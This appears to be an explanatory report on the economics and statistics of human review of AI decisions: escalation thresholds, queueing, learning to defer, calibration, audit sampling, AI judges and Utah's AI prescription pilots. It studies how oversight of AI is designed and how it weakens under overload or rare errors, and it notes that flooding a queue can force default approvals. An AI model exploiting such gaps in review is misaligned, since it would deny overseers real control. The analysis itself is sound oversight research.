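Priority rules move the wait from some cases to others. At 95 arrivals an hour, if the most urgent fifth go first, they wait about 37 seconds on average and the rest wait 12.2 minutes instead of 9.9. The overall average doesn't change as long as urgent and ordinary cases take equally long to review. If arrivals exceed capacity, the whole backlog falls on the low-priority cases, and some are never reviewed. An AI system usually ranks the cases too, so a dangerous case that looks harmless to it goes to the back of the queue.

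Pooling separate queues can save far more. When ten reviewers each have their own queue and receive 9.5 cases an hour, cases wait an average of 114 minutes, compared with 9.9 minutes in one shared queue. But pooling means giving up specialisation. If unfamiliar cases slow everyone down by 5%, the team's capacity falls to just over the 95 cases arriving each hour, and the average wait exceeds four hours, which is worse than keeping the queues separate. If only 80 cases arrive each hour, the same slowdown adds less than a minute.

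When no reviewer can reach a case in time, an automatic default decides it. *SARC* requires that default to be refusal, which prevents harm but also blocks legitimate actions. Approval by default keeps work moving but lets errors through. It also gives anyone who wants a bad decision approved a reason to flood the queue.

A firm can also slow down the AI systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When cases exceed it, the firm would delay work, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which would expose hurried checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping total review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and penalizing submissions beyond a sender's allowance. These limits reduce the AI's output, but they reveal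 an overload before reviewers respond to it by checking less.

Raising the escalation threshold leaves more decisions to the AI system, and some banks have set alert thresholds to suit the number of analysts they employ. If the ten-person team stops reviewing the 15 least risky of its 95 cases an hour, the average wait drops from 9.9 minutes to 1.2. If 4% of those 15 cases are wrong, reviewers would have caught 90% of the errors, and each error costs $300, the change loses $162 an hour. Two more reviewers would cost $80 an hour and cut the wait to 0.8 minutes, so hiring is cheaper if more than about 2% of the dropped cases are wrong.

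### Escalation rules that respond to the queue

A fixed threshold is too low when reviewers are overloaded and too high when they are idle. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, developed a rule that changes with the backlog. They note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, which is four million posts per reviewer per month. Under their rule, the platform sends a post to a reviewer if

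b × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period if the AI system's decision stands, ℓ is the number of periods in which people will see the post, and Q is the number of similar posts already waiting. The weight b sets how much avoiding loss matters relative to avoiding delay. With b = 0.1 and r = 0.5, a post that people will see for 200 periods goes to review if ten or fewer similar posts are waiting. A post that people will see for 20 periods goes to review if at most one is waiting.

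Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform that received 0.6 posts per period. Its reviewers could clear 0.45 posts per period when nine were on duty and 0.1 when two were. They compared each policy's losses with those of an idealised system with the same capacity but no waiting. Their rule came close to that benchmark for every post lifetime they tried, while the extra losses of policies that did not account for the queue generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of those policies adjusted to the known arrival rates and staffing levels, but it still did worse than their rule because it did not adjust to the cases actually waiting.

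The rule can fail when the AI system has to learn from the reviewers' verdicts. In another simulation, a simple learning version never sent one type of post to review because another type had the longer queue, so it never received the verdicts that would have shown that 95% of the unreviewed type were harmful. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving a priority place for one post at a time from types on which the system still has too little data.

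*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system sends an answer to an expert if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the delay it adds for later cases. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5 with no queue, the system escalates any answer with less than a 95% chance of being right. If the backlog adds $15 in delay, the cut-off falls to 80%. The system also starts with a low estimate of the model's accuracy and raises it only as experts confirm answers, because unchecked answers provide no evidence of accuracy. In tests on 50,000 medical questions with a small Qwen model, taking the queue into account made a large difference once cases began to accumulate, but none when experts finished each case before the next one arrived.

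In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) add periods in which the AI system becomes less reliable. Their threshold also rises with the backlog. When reliability drops, each unreviewed decision becomes riskier, which favours sending more cases to people, but the prospect of a crowded queue favours holding some back. Their result that the threshold should fall in such periods depends on the assumption that the first effect is stronger.

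Whatever escalation rule a firm uses, it must send some minimum number of cases to people to keep expected losses within its tolerance, and that minimum depends on the level of reliability. If the long-run average of that minimum exceeds the team's capacity, either the queue grows without end or the firm exceeds its loss tolerance. But staying below capacity on average does not guarantee short waits. Suppose a team can clear 100 cases an hour and receives 70 an hour for 90% of the time and 300 an hour for the rest. The average is 93, which is within capacity, but ten straight hours at the higher rate leave 2,000 cases waiting. The team then needs about 67 hours to clear them after arrivals return to 70 an hour.

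All three models assume that reviewers stay equally accurate however long the queue is. If people check less carefully as their workload grows, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts, these rules overestimate the value of sending a case to a busy team.

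## Which decisions are worth a person's time?

A review is worth its cost if, on average, it prevents a larger loss. Leaving queues aside for a moment, a firm should review a case if

p × d × L > c

Human review pays when p > c/(dL), where p is the probability that the AI system's decision is wrong, c is the cost per review, d is the detection rate and L is the loss per error. If a review costs $2 and detects 80% of errors, and each error loses $50, review pays when the chance of error is above 2/(0.8 × 50) = 5%. If each error loses $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%, or one case in 2,000.

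L covers only the harm the reviewer can still prevent. If half of a $50 loss has already happened when the reviewer opens the case, the threshold doubles to 10%.

Reviewers also overturn some decisions that were right, and every review delays a case. The fuller rule is

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M + D

where f is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, M the loss from each of those, and D the cost of the delay. The table assumes that a wrongful reversal costs as much as a missed error.

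| Costs included | Threshold at a $50 loss | Threshold at a $5,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| Plus wrongful reversals of 1% of correct decisions | 6.2% | 1.28% |
| Plus $1 of delay per case | 8.6% | 1.31% |

At a $5,000 loss, the reviewers' own mistakes matter far more than their wages and raise the threshold about 26-fold. But if a wrongful reversal costs only $50, perhaps because the customer calls and someone corrects it, the threshold is about 0.06% before counting delay.

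When more cases pass the test than reviewers have time for, the firm should rank them by the loss prevented per minute of review. Suppose review prevents 80% of the expected loss. A three-minute case with a 10% chance of a $50 error then prevents $4 on average, or $1.33 a minute. A 30-minute case with a 2% chance of a $2,000 error prevents $32, but only $1.07 a minute, so the firm should review the three-minute case first.

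### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed machines that read printed characters and had a "reject option", which let them leave uncertain characters unidentified. If an error costs L and a rejection costs c, the machine should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds c/L. This is the basic rule with a perfect reviewer, so the threshold for a $2 review and a $50 loss is 4% instead of 5%. Chow also worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Near a 4% threshold, 100 more rejections prevent about four errors, and each further batch prevents fewer.

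Chow's rule treats human review as a fixed cost, although people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by David Madras and co-authors, introduced "learning to defer", in which the system accounts for how accurate or biased the human decision-maker is likely to be before handing over a case.

The choice of which decisions to send to people can make a large difference. Suppose an AI system is right on 80% of handwritten claims and 90% of typed ones, while reviewers who decide the claims from scratch are right on 75% and 99%. A firm that escalates everything below 85% confidence sends the handwritten claims to people. Out of 100 claims of each kind, it gets 75 + 90 = 165 right, fewer than the 170 it would get without reviewers. If it sends the typed claims instead, it gets 179 right.

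Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a method in 2020 for training one model both to predict and to defer to a person. Mozannar and others later proved that finding the best combination of predicting and deferring is NP-hard in general, even for simple linear models, so no known method is fast in every case (Muric and Minton, 2026, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*). A practical obstacle is that the system needs examples of people's decisions on every kind of case, including those it would normally decide alone. When the reviewers leave, what the system has learned about them may no longer hold.

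### Two thresholds, and different thresholds for different errors

Many firms use a simpler rule, with two thresholds for the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The AI system pays claims below the lower threshold, refuses claims above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. If a review costs $2, reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, and wrongly paying or refusing a claim costs $50, the thresholds are 5% and 95%. If paying a fraudulent claim instead costs $5,000 and refusing a valid one costs $200, the thresholds are 0.05% and 98.75%.

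Muric and Minton look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within a fixed review budget, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. If both kinds of error matter equally, reviewing a case to which the AI system gives a probability of x prevents an average of x or 1 − x errors, whichever is smaller. Reviewing a case at 50% prevents half an error on average, and reviewing one at 95% prevents only a twentieth, so reviewers should start with the cases nearest 50%. Returns diminish quickly as they review more, especially when the AI system is confident about most cases.

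In their simulations of 10,000 cases, reviewing 20% raised the F1 score to about 0.93. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are genuine with the share of genuine cases that the system finds. On their company's system for matching records, they calculated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases reviewed. The second result is weak evidence. They had no verified answers for those records and estimated the errors from the system's own probabilities, so an overconfident system would have looked just as good.

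The right threshold also varies within a single document. A wrong digit in an invoice total can cost far more than a misspelt street name. Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, describe a database of battery tests in which people almost always check the battery's chemistry and capacity, while less important descriptions more often go in unchecked. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for such fields. A person should review a field if

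q < 1 − r − c/L

where q is the probability that the AI system read it correctly and r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. With r = 1% and a $2 review, a field with a $50 loss needs review below 95% confidence, and one with a $5,000 loss below 98.96%. If r is 5%, review never pays on a field that the AI system has a 96% chance of getting right, however large the loss.

That limit follows from assuming r is the same for easy and hard fields. The assumption suits a reviewer who re-enters the figure without looking at the AI system's answer. A reviewer who starts from that answer mostly leaves correct fields alone, so fewer errors remain when the AI system is more accurate. The rule with a detection rate fits this second kind of review better.

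### Calibration

All of these rules need the true probability of error, but firms usually have only the AI system's stated confidence. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule assumes fully known probabilities, which are rarely available in real problems, and cites findings that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off.

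Suppose a firm reviews every decision below 95% confidence. Each review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $50. On one type of case, the system reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. The firm doesn't review these cases, though a review would prevent $4 of losses on average, so it forgoes $2 a case. On another type, the system reports 93% confidence and is right 98% of the time. The firm reviews all of these, and each $2 review prevents only 80 cents of losses on average. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the riskier cases have the higher scores.

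A common measure, expected calibration error, groups decisions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Lonkar warns that it can hide differences between types of case. For example, a system might report 95% confidence on equal numbers of typed and handwritten forms, but be right on 99% of the typed forms and 91% of the handwritten ones. The measured error would be zero, even though the firm gains $1.60 by reviewing a handwritten form and loses $1.60 by reviewing a typed one. Reviewing all the forms would therefore gain the firm no more than reviewing none.

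A firm can recalibrate a system by comparing its scores with verified answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked the model whether each of about 42,000 statements was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true" as its next word. They then sorted these probabilities into 200 groups and replaced each one with the share of statements in its group that were true. Recalibration needs verified answers at every level of confidence, including for cases the firm would not otherwise review.

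How a firm obtains the score also matters. On a sample of 5,000 statements, classification using next-word probabilities was 73.3% accurate. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to state a probability instead, accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true. Stated probabilities are often rounded, which loses information, but newer reasoning models don't readily provide next-word probabilities.

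### How much reviewers add

A reviewer who sees the AI system's answer should do at least as well as one who doesn't, since the reviewer can ignore it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy by how closely each diagnosis matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

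The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their assessments moved about 18% closer to the system's but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the system was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the system was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI system did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

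The researchers attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI system's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 in the fitted model, compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray, so they partly counted the same information twice. The researchers calculated that it was usually best to give a case either to the AI system or to a radiologist working without it. This complicates escalation, because the uncertain cases sent to people are the ones where seeing the prediction did harm. However, the AI system dated from 2019, and a better one might mislead radiologists less often.

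The GPT-4o experiment tested such a division of work directly. Members of the public judged whether statements were true. They could search the web and earned money for each correct answer. In the second stage, each participant judged 40 statements under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
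| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

GPT-4o alone scored 73.3%, which was worse than when people handled only the uncertain cases but better than when they decided every case. In the first stage, when the model put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the model would have been no better than a coin toss. When the model was confident, people overruled it too often, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mainly to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain it was true than when the model put the probability at 50%.

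In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated what would happen with a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The share of statements worth sending to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy gain over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. At $2 a review, the price of one extra correct answer would rise from about $40 to about $70. If people decided every statement with the model's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for the model alone. These figures assume that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. The participants were amateurs, and experts with information that the model lacks would probably add more.

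Evidence from a working hospital system is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI system flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the system was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is too crude a measure to rule out that radiologists missed more of the system's errors.

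### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too. In real cancer screening and baggage checks, targets appear well under 1% of the time (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

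A more accurate AI system therefore lowers the value of review in two ways, because there are fewer errors to catch and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the error rate among reviewed cases falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50% as a result. If each missed error costs $50, the losses prevented by the average review fall from $2.00 to 12.5 cents. To justify a $2 review, a missed error would have to cost at least $800, up from $50.

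Wrongful reversals also become more common relative to corrected errors. At the lower error rate, 10,000 cases contain 50 errors, of which reviewers catch 25. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the other 9,950 cases, they create about 100 new errors, or four for each one they fix. Even if the reviews were free, they would save the firm money only if a missed error cost more than about four times as much as a wrongful reversal.

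The 50% detection rate is an assumption. Most of the experiments involve looking for objects in images, and reading insurance claims or code may differ. The problem is worst when a person has to approve everything. Selective escalation, in which the AI system sends people only its most doubtful cases, offers some protection. A fifth of those cases might be wrong even when the system's overall error rate is tiny, so reviewers would keep finding errors.

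Attempts to keep reviewers alert have mostly had little success. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Detection improved only when they inserted short bursts with many targets and told people how they had done, but this also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". Planting known errors among real cases may therefore measure the detection rate without raising it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention, which would help explain why instructions to be careful do little.

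### Checks that deter

People who submit claims or posts may behave differently if they expect somebody to check, so the probability of error may depend on what the firm reviews. The discussion so far has treated that probability as fixed. The economist Robert Townsend studied this problem in 1979 as "costly state verification". In his model, a borrower knows how much a business has earned, but the lender must pay for an inspection to find out, so the borrower is tempted to report low earnings and repay less. If inspections are not random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the lender inspects only if the borrower fails to repay a set amount. Townsend also showed that random inspections can cost even less, because the chance of being inspected may be enough to keep the borrower honest.

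The same reasoning gives a minimum review rate for insurance claims. If a false claim gains the claimant G, and getting caught means losing that gain and paying a penalty F, cheating stops paying when the review rate exceeds

G / (d × (G + F))

For a gain of $500, a penalty of $4,500 and 80% detection, the formula gives a review rate of 12.5%. At $2 per review, that adds 25 cents to the average cost of a claim. With no penalty, the formula gives 125%, so even reviewing every claim would not deter a claimant.

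The basic rule gives the wrong answer when reviews deter fraud. Once they have deterred most of it, the chance that any one claim is false may be far below the threshold, and each $2 review looks like a waste. But if the firm then stops reviewing, the fraud returns. The firm has to commit to reviewing claims even though it will seldom find a false one, and it has to choose those claims at random. If it reviews only claims above $1,000, people will soon submit many false claims for just under that amount.

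Random audits deter only people who know about them and care about the result. An AI system that nobody retrains will misread the same blurred invoice just as often, no matter how much of its work people review. Audits also measure the error rate, which is a separate reason to keep them.

### Losses that fall on other people

A firm that minimises its own costs counts only the losses it bears. Suppose a wrongly closed account costs a bank $50 in lost business and costs the customer another $450 in missed payments and wasted time. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, the bank reviews only cases with more than a 5% chance of error. If it counted both losses, the threshold would be 0.5%, as it should be. On average, skipping the review of a case with a 2% chance of error saves the bank $1.20 but leaves the bank and its customers together $6 worse off. If 5% of cases are above the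 5% threshold and 30% are above the 0.5% threshold, the bank reviews a sixth as many cases as it should.

A similar gap can exist between a firm and its workers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. In one example, the worker loses 6 units if the task fails and the employer loses 12, so the worker has less reason to check than the employer does. The model also predicts that a small difference in skill can move a worker from careful checking to none, even without laziness or misplaced trust. The paper's main results are theoretical, so how often this happens in real workplaces is an open question.

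Firms can also review too much. If an insurer overpays a claim by $50, it loses $50 but the customer gains it, so the two together lose very little. If it underpays by $50, the customer loses $50 and the insurer gains it, at least until somebody complains. An insurer that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore check too many payments and too few refusals.

Liability can bring the two thresholds closer. If every customer with a wrongly closed account recovered the full $450, the bank would bear the whole $500 loss and choose the 0.5% threshold itself. But if only one in ten claims compensation, the bank's expected loss is $95 and its threshold falls only to about 2.6%. For the threshold to reach 0.5%, the bank would have to pay each successful claimant $4,500.

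## When can checking a sample replace checking every case?

A firm can estimate how often its AI system is wrong from a small random sample, and the sample size it needs barely grows with the total number of decisions. If about 2% of decisions are wrong, reviewers have to check about 3,000 decisions to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. At $2 per check, the sample costs $6,000, while checking all of ten million decisions would cost $20 million.

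Whether a sample is enough depends on how much each error costs. Suppose each error costs $50 and reviewers catch 80% of them. At a 2% error rate, full review of the ten million decisions would prevent $8 million in losses, so the firm is $12 million better off checking only the sample. If each error costs $500, full review would prevent $80 million in losses, and the sample is useful only as an inexpensive way to establish that full review is worth its cost.

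### Sample size and volume

The number of cases to check is

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the error rate, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 in 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin. For a 2% error rate and a margin of half a point, n = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² = 3,012. The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula. It matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the total, in which case a small correction reduces n.

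| Decisions | Sample | Cost of the sample | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,315 | $4,630 | $20,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,924 | $5,848 | $200,000 |
| 1 million | 3,003 | $6,006 | $2 million |
| 10 million | 3,011 | $6,022 | $20 million |

Precision costs much more than volume. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point quadruples the sample to about 12,000.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they catch 80% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, they will report an error rate of about 2.6% when the true rate is 2%. To reduce these mistakes, a firm could have three people judge every case in the sample for $18,000, less than a thousandth of the cost of full review.

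### When reviewers find no errors

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3 / n

If a firm checks 30,000 cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The checks cost $60,000. If they turned up one error, the firm could claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, finding none shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 8,000.

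### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories faced the same problem long before AI. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a method for deciding from a sample whether to accept a whole batch of parts. An inspector who checks only a sample may reject a good batch (the producer's risk) or accept a bad one (the consumer's risk). A sampling plan limits both risks by setting the sample size and the number of defects allowed in the sample.

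The international standard ISO 2859-1 contains tables of sampling plans. For a batch of 20,000 and an acceptable error rate of 1%, the usual plan is to check 315 items and accept the batch if no more than seven are defective. Under tightened inspection, the limit falls to five.

| True error rate in the batch | Accepted, normal inspection | Accepted, tightened inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.5% | 90% |
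| 2% | 70% | 40% |
| 4% | 6% | 1% |

Inspectors switch to the tightened plan when two of any five consecutive batches fail, and switch back when five in a row pass. If five batches fail under the tightened plan, inspection stops until the producer fixes the process. After a long run of good batches, inspectors may move to a reduced plan with a sample of 125. An insurer could treat each day's AI decisions as a batch and follow the same rules, reviewing more decisions when the system's record worsens and fewer when it improves.

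Dodge and Romig also had inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. With the normal plan above and reviewers who catch everything, the average share of errors left after inspection never exceeds about 1.4%, however bad the batches are. Checking 315 decisions costs $630. At a true error rate of 1%, occasional full checks raise the average cost to about $1,200 a batch, compared with $40,000 for checking every decision. However, the decisions have to wait for the result, or at least be reversible.

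### Getting the same answer from fewer checks

Stratified sampling divides cases into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. Suppose an AI system is confident about 90% of its decisions and wrong on 0.5% of those, and is wrong on 15.5% of the other 10%. The overall error rate is again 2%. Checking 972 confident decisions and 555 doubtful ones estimates that rate to within half a point, so 1,527 checks are enough where a simple random sample would need 3,012. Without the weighting, the estimate would be about 6%. Leaving out the confident decisions would be worse still, because reviewers would miss every mistake the system was sure about. Banks sample transactions below their alert thresholds for the same reason.

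The AI system's stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it is used only to sort the cases into groups for sampling. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this method on multiple-choice answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 80.5% of which were right. They simulated audits of 200 answers. When each confidence group received checks in proportion to its size, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. When every group received the same number of checks, the error was 4.56 points, worse than the 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample. Most answers were in one high-confidence group, so equal numbers put too many checks on tiny groups.

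Sequential sampling saves checks by letting reviewers stop early. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that keeps a running score. To tell a 1% error rate from a 3% rate, with a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other, each error adds 1.10 to the score and each correct decision subtracts 0.02. Reviewers stop when the score reaches 2.94 or -2.94. They accept the lower rate after 145 correct decisions in a row, and the higher one if they find three errors in the first 20. On average they need about 290 checks if the true rate is 1% and 200 if it is 3%, compared with roughly 500 for a sample of fixed size. Wald's stopping scores account for checking the results after every decision, but a firm that plans a fixed sample and stops as soon as the result looks good will pass too many bad systems.

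### Adding cheap AI judgments

An AI reviewer can judge far more cases than people can, but its own mistakes bias the result. If it rejects 90% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones, it will report an error rate of 2.78% when the truth is 2%. Choi and colleagues use human labels to correct this. Rewritten for errors, their formula is

error rate = (r − a) / (b − a)

where r is the share of all decisions that the AI reviewer rejects, a the share of right decisions it rejects and b the share of wrong ones. People have to label some cases to estimate a and b. With the best mix of labels, the combination costs less than human labels alone if

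(√A + √(kD))² < p(1 − p)

Here k is the price of an AI judgment divided by the price of a human label. A = [(1 − p)√(a(1 − a)) + p√(b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)² reflects uncertainty about the AI reviewer's mistakes, and D = r(1 − r) / (b − a)² reflects chance variation in the cases it judges.

If human labels cost $2 each, an estimate to within half a point costs $6,000 with people alone. Adding the AI reviewer described above lowers the cost to about $4,400 at Luna's price of 0.05 cents per judgment, but raises it to $6,300 at a top model's price of 4.4 cents. An AI reviewer that rejected 5% of correct decisions would never save money at this error rate, because its false alarms would outnumber the real errors.

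Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers, making 56 pairs. Six pairs needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample on text questions, and none did on questions with images. At $2 a label, only four of those six would have saved money. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but an AI reviewer that approved every answer would have been about 80% accurate. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as doing without it.

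This comparison makes the AI reviewer look less useful than it could be, because it uses the human labels only to measure the AI reviewer's mistakes. If people label a random sample, the same labels also measure the error rate directly. Prediction-powered inference, a method introduced in 2023, uses the labels for both purposes. It takes the AI reviewer's average verdict over many cases and adds the average difference between human and AI verdicts on the cases that people also judged. Later versions give the AI judgments less weight when they are less useful. The table shows how many human labels are needed at a 2% error rate when AI judgments cost almost nothing.

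| Method | AI reviewer rejects 1% of right decisions | AI reviewer rejects 5% of right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3,012 | 3,012 |
| Labels only correct the AI reviewer | 2,078 | 10,255 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 1,804 | 7,497 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 1,282 | 2,330 |

If the AI reviewer's judgments get full weight, the method needs fewer human labels roughly when the reviewer disagrees with people less often than the AI system is wrong. So as AI systems improve, their AI reviewers have to improve too. Using the best weight avoids most of this problem, but a firm has to estimate that weight from the same labels, which can add a lot of uncertainty when there are few of them.

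*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines AI judgments with Wald's test. For each case, the procedure chooses whether to ask the AI reviewer, a person, or the AI reviewer first and then perhaps a person. It stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI. The savings were largest when human review was moderately expensive. The procedure behaved almost as if it used only people when human review was cheap, and almost as if it used only AI when human review was very expensive. In the model, human verdicts are always correct, so real savings would probably be smaller.

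### Document review in lawsuits

Courts have let software and samples replace a person reading every document. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which lawyers used to find by reading everything. In a 2012 RAND study, Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras found that review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents.

Instead of reading every document, lawyers can label some, train software on the labels and let it rank the rest. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared the two methods in 2011, using data from a public research competition. On average, the software-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents (a measure called recall) while people read only 1.9% of all the documents. People reading everything found 59%. The comparison somewhat favoured software because it used the most successful software-assisted teams, one of which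 Cormack had led. Still, full human review clearly missed too many relevant documents to be treated as a perfect standard.

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck approved this kind of review for about three million emails. The lawyers were to check a random sample of 2,399 at the start, train the software over several rounds, and then check another 2,399 from the emails it had discarded. The defendant wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, at $5 each, but Peck refused to set a cut-off before seeing the results. The same year, a Virginia court allowed the defendants to use software in a case over collapsed aircraft hangars. They had estimated that reading two million documents would take 20,000 hours, cost $2 million and find about 60% of the relevant ones, and they proposed a target of 75% for the software.

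The law made this easier because it required only a reasonable search in proportion to the case, so missing some documents was acceptable. Recall, the share of relevant documents found, is hard to measure when relevant documents are rare. Suppose software finds 30,000 relevant emails and discards three million others, and a sample of 2,399 discarded emails contains 12 relevant ones. The best estimate is that the software missed 15,000, but the 95% range runs from about 8,000 to 26,000, so recall could be from 53% to 80%.

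### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that moves from checking every case to checking a sample. The state approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and it offers no oral drugs.

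According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample of cases, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology reports a weekly sample, while ABC News reports a monthly sample of 10%. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

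The subscription price would be hard to sustain if physicians reviewed every prescription. At an assumed $150 an hour, having two physicians each spend three minutes on a prescription costs $15, or three months' subscription. Having one physician check a tenth of prescriptions reduces the average cost to 75 cents per prescription. The company also remains liable when fewer prescriptions are reviewed. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its terms of service may not exclude responsibility for harm from the system's outputs.

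The stages provide weak statistical evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the rule of three supports only the conclusion that the event rate is below about 1 in 170. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, includes blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for physicians to review the first 250 patients before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Even if none of those 1,250 patients had a serious adverse event, that would support only a rate below about 1 in 400.

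Agreement is also an awkward measure because physicians disagree with each other. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, the share approved by at least one physician rose to 97%. No one reviewed the approved cases again, so the second review could only raise the figure. The system would miss a 95% target on the first figure and meet it on the second.

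### What a sample can miss

Checking a sample corrects very few errors. In ten million decisions with a 2% error rate, 3,000 checks will find about 60 of the 200,000 mistakes. Sampling reduces the rest only if the firm uses the results to fix a cause, such as a misread form, or to retrain the system on the reviewers' labels.

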